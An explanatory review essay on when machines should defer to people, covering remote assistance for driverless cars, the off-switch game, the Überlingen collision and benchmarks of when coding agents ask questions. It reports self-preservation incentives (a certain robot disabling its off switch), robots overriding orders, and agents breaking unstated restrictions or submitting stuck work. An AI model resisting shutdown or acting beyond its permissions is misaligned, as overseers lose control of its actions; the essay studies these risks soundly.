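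In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), people wearing headsets used a simulated robot to inspect a virtual forest for toxic waste, with a one-second delay on their controls. They either shared control with the robot's software or switched control back and forth. In an earlier study by the same team, people who preferred switching said it was mainly because it gave them control over the robot, so the researchers now asked how much in control people felt. The two methods produced similar outcomes. A preference for being in control is therefore weak evidence that a design works better, and experiments need to measure preference and performance separately.

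### How much does an adviser know about the scene?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around the vehicle and what is likely to happen next. Since the 1980s, automation researchers have worried that automation takes over the routine work that maintains people's situation awareness and skills, but leaves them the rare cases it can't handle. A person who has driven for an hour knows that the lorry ahead keeps braking, while a remote adviser who joins when the car stops has to work that out from a screen.

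Mutzenich (2022), in a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to build situation awareness, argues that they will inevitably have less of it than someone in the vehicle. The review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* describes remote operation as a fundamentally different task from driving in the car, with a higher workload and less ability to intervene in time. It questions the assumption that remote staff can easily replace people in the vehicle, while some companies propose that one person supervise more than 30 vehicles.

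Remote drivers and advisers both lose information that a driver in the car would have. A remote driver can't feel the car accelerate or hear the traffic, but gets some recent context from driving continuously. An adviser starts without that context for each car. Tener and Lanir tried to make up for this with a touchscreen interface that displays road signs from before the car stopped and warns of what lies ahead. It also always shows whether the car, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control.

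Colley and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events, two of them by driving remotely. Participants complained that they had too little information to control the truck consciously and were unsure when it could take over again.

The best evidence against these worries is a German simulator test described in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023). The 34 participants had professional backgrounds that met the legal criteria for a technical supervisor, the German role for someone who assists highly automated vehicles. They gained sufficient situation awareness and resolved typical requests for help quickly, even while doing a second task that kept their minds busy.

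This suggests that trained people can join a scene, understand it and give useful advice, at least in a well-designed workplace. But the participants knew when a car needed them. It is much harder to notice that a car has gone wrong when it hasn't asked for help, or to take over suddenly after an uneventful hour. An adviser who answers a stationary car and then moves on doesn't need to do either, but one who has to watch a car outside the conditions it was designed for may need to do both, so we can't assume the German result holds for that job.

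Tener and Lanir also argue that advice is safer because it leaves the manoeuvres to the software. They cite crash rates of 0.41 per million miles for Waymo's cars and 2.78 for human drivers. But those figures cover ordinary driving, most of which involves no remote help. They don't measure how the car performs just after a person has advised it, when it may be acting on information it can't check.

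### Mostly students and simulators

Participants in these experiments were often young, and many were new to teleoperation. Nearly nine in ten of Nick and colleagues' participants were students. Researchers recruited 16 male students for the robotics experiment in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026). *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) used full-sized vehicles, which is an improvement on a simulator, but 13 of its 18 participants had little or no experience, and the driving took place on a course marked with cones.

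The studies with experts had a different weakness, which was that the experts did not operate a real car. The eight in Munich rated videos. Tener and Lanir's 14 experienced remote operators used a clickable prototype of 175 screens, in which an animation showed what the car would do. Such a test can reveal a confusing button, but not what happens when a real car carries out a command badly.

Small samples are less of a problem when every participant tries every design, as in ROADS. Someone who is quick with a mouse is quick in all three conditions, so a large difference between the designs probably reflects the designs themselves. Older or more experienced operators would probably find dragging a long path tedious too. The exact workload scores and the number of cars one person can handle are less likely to carry over to them.

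Volunteers also work under unusually good conditions. A session of ROADS lasted about 80 minutes, and Colley and colleagues describe the participants as alert and refreshed, whereas Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. A volunteer also knows that a request is coming and that nobody will get hurt, while a remote agent may answer hundreds of easy questions before one that matters.

Rare mistakes are the hardest thing to study this way. The 23 participants in ROADS received 690 requests in total. If none of their answers had been dangerous, and each request is treated as a separate test, the true rate of dangerous answers could still plausibly be as high as one in 230. At that rate, if a company's staff gave 10,000 answers a day, about 43 of them would be dangerous.

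## When should a machine follow advice, and when should it refuse?

A fleet of cars that gets 10,000 human answers a day will get some wrong ones, and a car's software can't identify them from the answers alone. But it can treat each answer as evidence from a source that is usually right and combine it with sensor data. A single human answer then carries less weight than one might expect.

### What one answer is worth

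Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus, and its software estimates a 90 percent probability that the bus's signals are on. The software asks a remote agent, who gets such questions wrong 2 percent of the time whether the signals are on or off. The agent says they are off. The numbers are hypothetical.

Imagine 1,000 stops like this one. The signals are active in 900 of them, and the agent wrongly says "off" in 18 of those. They are inactive in the other 100, and the agent correctly says "off" in 98. The car therefore hears "off" 116 times, and the signals are active in 18 of those cases, or 15.5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

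odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of hearing "off" if active ÷ chance of hearing "off" if inactive) = 9 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.18

The answer has lowered the car's estimate of *p*, the probability that the signals are active, from 90 percent to 15.5 percent. Whether that is low enough for the car to go depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that passing the bus wrongly is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly. Going then has an expected loss of 100*p*, and waiting has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so going is better only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. At 15.5 percent, the expected loss from going is about 18 times that from waiting, so the car should wait or ask again.

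| Agent's error rate | Probability that the signals are active after "off" | Should the car go? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | No |
| 2% | 15.5% | No |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | No |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | Yes |

Going would be justified only if the agent's error rate were below about 1 in 900. To show with reasonable confidence that its staff were that accurate, a company would need to review about 2,700 of their answers to such questions and find no mistakes.

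Even if the car's initial estimate had been only 50 percent, "off" would have lowered it to 2 percent, which is still too high to release the car. An agent with a 2 percent error rate can release the car only if the car's initial estimate was below about one third.

With lower stakes, the same answer is good enough. Suppose the car is 90 percent sure that an object in the lane is solid, the agent says it's an empty bag, and hitting a solid object at walking pace would be only five times as bad as waiting. The car should go if the chance that the object is solid is below about 17 percent, and the agent's answer brings it below that. A company that gives all human answers the same weight will therefore get some of these cases wrong.

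Software that replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer behaves as if the agent never made mistakes. This behavior is one possible explanation of the Austin school bus incident.

### Asking again with the same picture

If a second agent's mistakes were independent of the first's, two "off" answers would bring the probability down to about 0.4 percent, and the car could go. Asking again delays a car only slightly, though a second interruption may bother a software agent's user more.

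But the second agent will probably look at the same video. If glare has washed out the red lights, both agents may give the same wrong answer. Suppose half of the 2 percent error rate comes from images that mislead every agent and half from independent mistakes. Both agents will then wrongly say "off" about 1 percent of the time, instead of 0.04 percent, and the probability is still 8.6 percent after they agree. Adding more agents barely helps, because even with the majority verdict of a large panel, it would be about 8.3 percent.

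The first answer is also weaker evidence because the agent and the car rely on the same cameras. The calculation assumed that the agent's errors were independent of the software's. But an agent who errs on 2 percent of all questions may err far more often on bad images, which are likely to be why the car asked. If the error rate on those images is 10 percent, the answer leaves the car's estimate at 50 percent. The software should therefore use the agent's error rate for questions like the one it is asking.

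Evidence from a new source helps more than another opinion about the existing evidence. The car could wait a few seconds for a better view, or check the laser scanner for an extended stop arm. Waiting also solves the problem once the bus drives off.

### When a robot can improve on its orders

Some instructions express what a person wants, such as a quieter route, rather than a fact, such as whether a bus's signals are active. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows such orders literally with one that tries to work out the preferences behind them.

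In their model, each action has features, such as the time it takes and how smooth the ride is, and the person attaches a weight to each feature. The weighted sum is the action's value. The person knows the weights and the robot doesn't. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. The person makes mistakes, but expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

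probability of ordering an action ∝ exp(value ÷ β)

The number β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 2, someone choosing between actions worth 3 and 1 orders the better one about 73 percent of the time. As β approaches zero, the person always orders the best action, and a very large β makes the orders random.

An obedient robot does as it is told, while a second kind estimates the person's preference weights from all the orders so far, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, and takes the action that scores best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Many orders together show what the person cares about, so the robot can recognise and correct a later order given by mistake. The robot takes longer to learn from an error-prone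 person, but in the long run it has more mistakes to correct.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of these features could do worse than the obedient robot. Imagine a delivery robot whose model covers time and battery use but not noise. Its owner orders a longer route at night to avoid waking the neighbours. The long route has no advantage in the robot's model, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the short one. Further orders won't fix this, because the robot has no way to represent noise. A car whose model covered only collisions and delay would likewise treat "stay behind the bus" as a mistake whenever the lane was clear.

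Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. Robots with them still outperformed the obedient robot and followed orders more often than they would have with the correct model. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot too many possible explanations for an order rather than too few.

The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in the simulation, and checks whether any set of weights could make each one the best choice. If many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen those of the others.

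No people took part in these simulations, and real mistakes follow patterns that the formula leaves out. This robot would mistake a tired agent who keeps misreading the same sign for someone with a consistent preference. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better, and eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. That advice is sensible for preferences but less useful for the school bus, because the agent there was reporting a fact, and obeying a false report doesn't serve anyone's preferences.

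### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist an order to stop. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so disabling its off switch helps it succeed, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

The robot has an action in mind that is worth some amount U to a person. U may be negative, and the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act at once and bypass the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is:

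Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's uncertainty. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the best thing the robot can do alone. For a person who allows every good action and blocks every bad one, this becomes:

Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

The incentive to wait is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so the incentive to wait is 3.

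Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong choice 40 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth only 3, so the robot does better by acting immediately. In this example, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is below 30 percent. If the robot were certain that the action was worth +10, any chance of human error would make waiting worse than acting. A machine that is certain of its objective and its facts therefore has no reason to accept correction from a fallible person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this to several other models of imperfect people and finds that, in each, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

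Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's permission responds to the action's real value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of an informed person's judgement. This benefit grows when the robot is more uncertain. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random.

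In their example of when waiting doesn't help, a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler has little idea when the car should stop.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

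The result also depends on several assumptions that remote assistance doesn't fully meet. The robot and the person must have the same goal, asking must have no drawbacks, and switching off must be harmless, which it isn't for a car in a traffic lane. The person must also know what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by treating the value as a random draw that the human can see and the robot can't. A remote human assistant looking at a few seconds of video doesn't have that information.

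### When each side knows something different

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person sees everything. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. The user can't see this. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

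| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, because running legacy code on the wrong system does little harm. The assistant therefore does best by sometimes acting without permission, even when the user is perfectly rational.

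They would do even better if the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had. The user could then approve only the matching combinations, for an average of 2. This is a good reason to show remote staff what the car has detected as well as ask them a question.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side sees everything the other sees, that side can make the decision alone. The theorem assumes that both sides make perfect use of what they see. A remote agent mostly sees what the car's own cameras record, but the car may still need to defer, because people interpret some scenes better than the software does. Companies employ remote agents for this reason. The theorem supports deferring much more strongly when the person has information that the car lacks.

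### The case for binding commands

People sometimes have such information. Suppose the fire service tells the operations centre that gas is leaking in a street, and an agent orders the car not to enter. The car's cameras and laser scanner show an empty road, and nothing the car can detect supports the order.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a robot with an exact model of what a person wanted would still need an off switch, because it might lack a fact that makes its plan disastrous. Software that weighs the order as evidence could reach the right decision, but only if its model allows for dangers its sensors can't detect. Otherwise it will treat the order as a mistake, as the delivery robot did with the quiet route. A binding command works even if the designers never considered a particular danger, such as gas.

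A machine that is allowed to refuse commands can also refuse good ones. Suppose agents send a car 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous, and the car's safety check wrongly blocks 1 in 200 of the rest. The check might catch all 10 dangerous commands, but it would also block about 50 good ones. That is acceptable if each wrong refusal causes only a short wait, but not if the car refuses to move out of the way of an ambulance. Shared control has the same problem when the car detects an object that isn't there.

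These are good arguments for making some commands binding, but not every answer. The agent in the gas example has a separate source of information. An agent who reads a traffic light from the car's own video usually doesn't, and may be wrong for the same reason as the car. Companies could let agents mark commands that rest on outside information, and the car could then give those commands more weight. The marking would need protection against misuse, since a false report of a gas leak would influence the car as much as a true one. Software agents face a similar risk from false statements about their surroundings.

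### Refusing to go and refusing to stop

A car that refuses to go usually stays where it is, so a wrong refusal causes a delay, but if it refuses to stop, it keeps moving after a person has judged that it shouldn't, and a mistake can kill someone. The school bus calculation shows why the two kinds of refusal should have different rules.

Suppose a moving car's software is 99.9 percent sure that the road ahead is safe, but an agent with a 2 percent error rate tells it to stop. The order raises the probability of danger from 0.1 percent to about 4.7 percent. If driving into danger is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever that probability is above about 1 percent, so it should obey even though the agent is probably wrong. It should ignore the order only if the software was already more than about 99.98 percent sure that the road was safe.

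The car should therefore obey a person who says "stop" but check before obeying the same person's "go", because a mistaken "go" can do more harm than a mistaken "stop". This holds even if the car trusts the person equally in both cases.

It is safer to make orders to stop binding, and to accept some needless stops, though a car could in principle do this calculation for each order. A result of "keep going" depends on the software's very high confidence estimate being justified, and that estimate may be just as high when the software has missed a hazard. In the off-switch game, too, overconfidence removes the robot's reason to wait.

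Stopping a car can be dangerous too, for example on a railway crossing or in a fast lane. A car ordered to stop should therefore always obey, but it may choose how, as long as it reaches the nearest safe stopping place as soon as it can.

A car would be right to ignore the toddler's attempt to stop it, but a company can deal with this apparent counterexample by deciding who has access to the button. It doesn't need to give the car general permission to judge whether the person who pressed it was being sensible. In a related example from Milli and colleagues, a car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Here too, the car mainly needs to know who is giving the order.

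### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had received opposite instructions from a person and a machine, and the rules weren't clear enough about which to follow.

The Tupolev passenger jet, flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing cargo jet, flying from Bergamo to Brussels, were at the same altitude on crossing paths. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS computers coordinate and issue opposite instructions, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

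BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew has just begun to descend |
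| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order ended the discussion, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew correctly followed their TCAS instruction and also descended. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions.

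The manuals make the Tupolev crew's choice easy to understand. Their operations manual called air traffic control the main condition for avoiding collisions and listed the TCAS instruction to climb as a recommendation, though it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left the choice of action to pilots' "best judgement and full authority". The correct rule, that a pilot with conflicting instructions "should follow the RA" (the TCAS instruction), was in ICAO's training guidance from 1997, which it attached to a letter to its member states.

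*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning. Seventeen months before those two flights collided, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. All 677 people on board survived, though some were seriously injured. According to Albright, under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict.

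Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says. ICAO approved amended procedures for 2003. The current British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, goes further and says pilots should follow the instruction even if they believe they can see the other aircraft.

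There are good reasons to give TCAS priority in those seconds. It coordinates both aircraft, while the controller was instructing only one. Its information is also more current. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds and didn't show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. He was also working alone at two workstations, with his visual conflict alarm out of service, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

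TCAS has priority for one narrow task, and controllers direct the traffic the rest of the time, so none of this shows that machines should generally overrule people. A different system might reasonably give the person priority. But someone has to decide beforehand which source has priority, because a crew with 36 seconds left can't work out which is more reliable, and because both crews have to follow the same rule. The Boeing's crew did what the current rule requires and died because the other crew did something else.

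Engineers can also prepare for one side breaking the rule. Before the accident, they had developed a change to TCAS that would have reversed its instructions once both aircraft were descending. According to the BFU, this would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction. TCAS version 7.1 later addressed problems with these reversals.

Remote driving can produce the same kind of conflict even faster. A remote driver might accelerate while the car's own software brakes for a pedestrian. The company has to decide in advance which command takes priority, and the driver has to know. Braking should normally take priority, for the same reason that a person's order to stop should. The driver also needs to see immediately that the car has overridden the command, or they may press the accelerator harder.

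## When should a language-model agent stop and ask?

An agent that writes code or searches a database can often guess and repair the damage later, unlike a driverless car at a traffic light that has gone out. Such an agent should ask when the mistake it might avoid would do more harm, on average, than interrupting the user. This is simple to calculate if the agent can accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong, but agents often estimate that badly.

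### From a gap to an answer

Many gaps in a request appear only once the work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a database. The request looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of "quick". When the model Claude Opus 4.6 could read the benchmark's requests and ask questions but not look at the databases, it found 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could look.

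After detecting a gap, the agent should first check whether the project's documents define the term, since a user will be annoyed by a question the agent could have answered by reading a file. If the documents don't define it, the agent can guess a limit or ask the user for one.

The wording of a question matters because a vague one makes the user work out what information is missing. "How many seconds count as quick?" is much easier to answer than "Can you clarify the request?" Offering two or three possible limits may be easier still, as remote operators found it easier to choose a path for a car than to draw one.

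The agent then has to use the answer and check the result. Suppose the user says 25 seconds and the query finds no stops. The database may record times in milliseconds, or the user may have been wrong, so the agent should look again before it reports zero. This cycle of noticing a gap, asking and continuing with the answer is called a clarification loop. It differs from an approval prompt, where the agent asks permission for an action it has already chosen.

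### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

The rule for deciding whether to ask is:

ask if (chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess) > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes and answering a question would take the user 10 minutes. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 10 percent, guessing wastes only 6 minutes on average, so it should act. The break-even point is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percent.

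Deleting the wrong customer records might do harm equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes of work, or about four working weeks. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.1 percent. An agent that uses the same confidence threshold for every decision will therefore ask too often about small matters or too rarely about large ones.

The agent can also avoid a large loss without asking if it backs up the records first. A wrong deletion might then take only 20 minutes to reverse, and the break-even point rises to 50 percent. An agent can reasonably act on a guess when the action is easy to undo, as long as it tells the user what it assumed.

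The simple rule assumes that an answer always prevents the mistake. If it works only half the time, asking is worth half as much, and the break-even point in the first example doubles to 33 percent. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to agents that help people.

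A wrong guess is usually harder to fix once the agent has built several hours of work on it, which is a reason to ask early. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a study by Feng and colleagues of research agents, in which questions asked at the planning stage gave the most benefit relative to the burden of asking them. An agent can't foresee every question, but it can ask the ones it already has in a single message and interrupt again only if a new one justifies it.

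### Robots that ask when more than one option remains

The rule needs a probability, but a language model's stated confidence may be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to guarantee a chosen rate of success even when confidence scores are unreliable. It was the first paper to apply the method to robots that plan with language models.

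In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
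3. Beforehand, the researchers do the same for 400 practice situations in which they know the right answer. For each one they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off. For a success rate of 85 percent, the basic method takes the 341st of the 400 scores.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If only one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

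Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. The right option met that threshold in about 85 percent of the practice situations, and should do so about as often in similar new ones. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. Although the metal bowl is less likely, options with similar probabilities were right too often in the practice situations for the robot to rule it out. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.9, the robot would act without asking.

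If the person chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter than in step 4, so that the guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence for the particular practice situations they collected. To extend the guarantee to whole tasks with several steps, they score each practice task by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step.

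In the kitchen tests, the target success rate was 85 percent, and the robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time while asking for help in 67 percent of trials. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities had to ask in 81 percent of trials to do equally well, and a robot that never asked was right only 62 percent of the time. With a worse model, the method asks more often rather than making more mistakes. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the method still reached its target but asked in 86 percent of cases.

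The guarantee covers all tasks together, including those where a person helped, so it is much weaker for the decisions the robot makes alone. An 85 percent target allows up to 15 failures in 100 tasks. If the robot asks for help in 67 of them, all 15 failures could fall among the other 33, and nearly half of its unaided decisions could be wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that new situations come from the same range as the practice ones. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. The text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be physically able to do what it plans. In the kitchen, correct plans did not always lead to finished tasks, and the overall success rate was 76 percent.

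The method also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. Fetching the wrong drink and heating a metal bowl each count as one failure. Designers could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but they would need to sort the tasks beforehand and collect practice situations for each kind.

Later researchers have tried to get the same guarantee with fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options in the set, which reduced requests for help. *CovNav* (2026) uses the set for a robot that searches for objects. When the result is uncertain, the robot's language model reasons for longer, so it can sometimes decide without asking a person.

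It would be hard to give a general coding agent this kind of guarantee. Its users keep bringing new projects, so the next task may not resemble the practice tasks, and its possible actions don't fit neatly into five lettered options.

### What coding agents gained by asking

Tests of coding agents usually include a complete description of each task, so they can't show whether an agent asks when it should. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this using 500 real software problems with known solutions. The language model GPT-4o rewrote each problem's description as a short summary that left out details needed to solve the problem, such as error messages and code.

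A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full description and the locations of the files that needed changing, and had to reply "I don't have that information" to questions about anything else. The agents worked under three conditions: with the full description, with the summary alone, and with the summary and a requirement to question the user.

Asking helped every model, raising the number of solved problems by up to 74 percent compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reached only 54 percent of its own. But Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps per problem when it could ask, about 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

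These gains probably overstate what the same agents would have gained from ordinary users. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real reports that people had judged too vague. The real ones contained more error messages, code and references to files, so an agent can work out more from them without help.

In a second experiment, the agents could choose whether to ask questions. They received either the full description or the summary, and their instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. The table compares the mildest and strongest instructions.

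| Model | Instruction | Asked when nothing was missing | Failed to ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mild | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mild | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mild | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of task apart. It mostly made Llama ask about everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

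Half of the descriptions in this experiment were incomplete, so needless questions may be more common in practice than the results suggest. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 requests lack something important. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask for clarification on 90 of those and on 324 of the 900 complete requests, so nearly four out of five interruptions would be needless. Claude Sonnet 4 would ask for clarification on 82 incomplete requests and 27 complete ones.

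The models also differed in how they asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, used six to get about the same amount of information, and then often ignored the answers. After the user told it which files to change, it searched for them again, and it solved slightly fewer problems with this information than without it.

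### How much better are the newest agents?

All of those models are now old. In early 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested newer ones on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing fact only if the agent asked specifically about it.

The models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rarely noticed that facts were missing and worked confidently from false assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed missing facts more often, but sometimes submitted its work even though it recognised that it was stuck.

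Agents have improved a lot since then. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 77 percent, Grok 4.7 76 percent, GPT 6 Astra 65 percent and GPT-5.4 10 percent. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 is now listed at 38 percent, up from 24 originally, so changes to the test may explain some of the improvement, but the best models still score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 does now.

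An agent can't solve these tasks without finding every gap, so the best agents must now ask most of the questions they need to. The ranking doesn't show how many needless questions they ask as well. Trinh and colleagues have a separate measure for this, called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about. If an agent finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80 percent but its precision is only 8 percent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. Without this figure for the newest models, it is unclear whether their better results come entirely from better judgement or partly from asking about everything.

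Asking often is not enough for an agent to build what the user wants. In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models long programming projects in which a simulated user gradually revealed the requirements. Claude Opus 5 asked the user something in 55 percent of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 percent, yet their final programs passed 52.2 and 51.5 percent of the tests for the requested features. Hy3 asked in 54 percent of its turns and passed 39 percent. These three results only weakly support Deng and colleagues' argument that frequent questions help models recover what the user wants.

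### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent may notice that it doesn't know what "quick" means, but it is much less likely to notice a missing rule about what it mustn't do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 tasks, removing or blurring the goal, the background information or the restrictions. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The table shows the average results when information was completely missing.

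| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent with no clear goal usually failed in a way the user would notice. When the restrictions were left unstated, the agent finished as often as when they were stated, but it broke them almost every time. The user would receive what looked like good work, perhaps produced with files the agent should not have opened.

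It is somewhat unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it, and some of these tasks may have given no sign that a restriction existed. But people also leave obvious-seeming rules out of real requests, and the rule for asking can't help an agent that sees no chance of being wrong. Huang and colleagues sensibly advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

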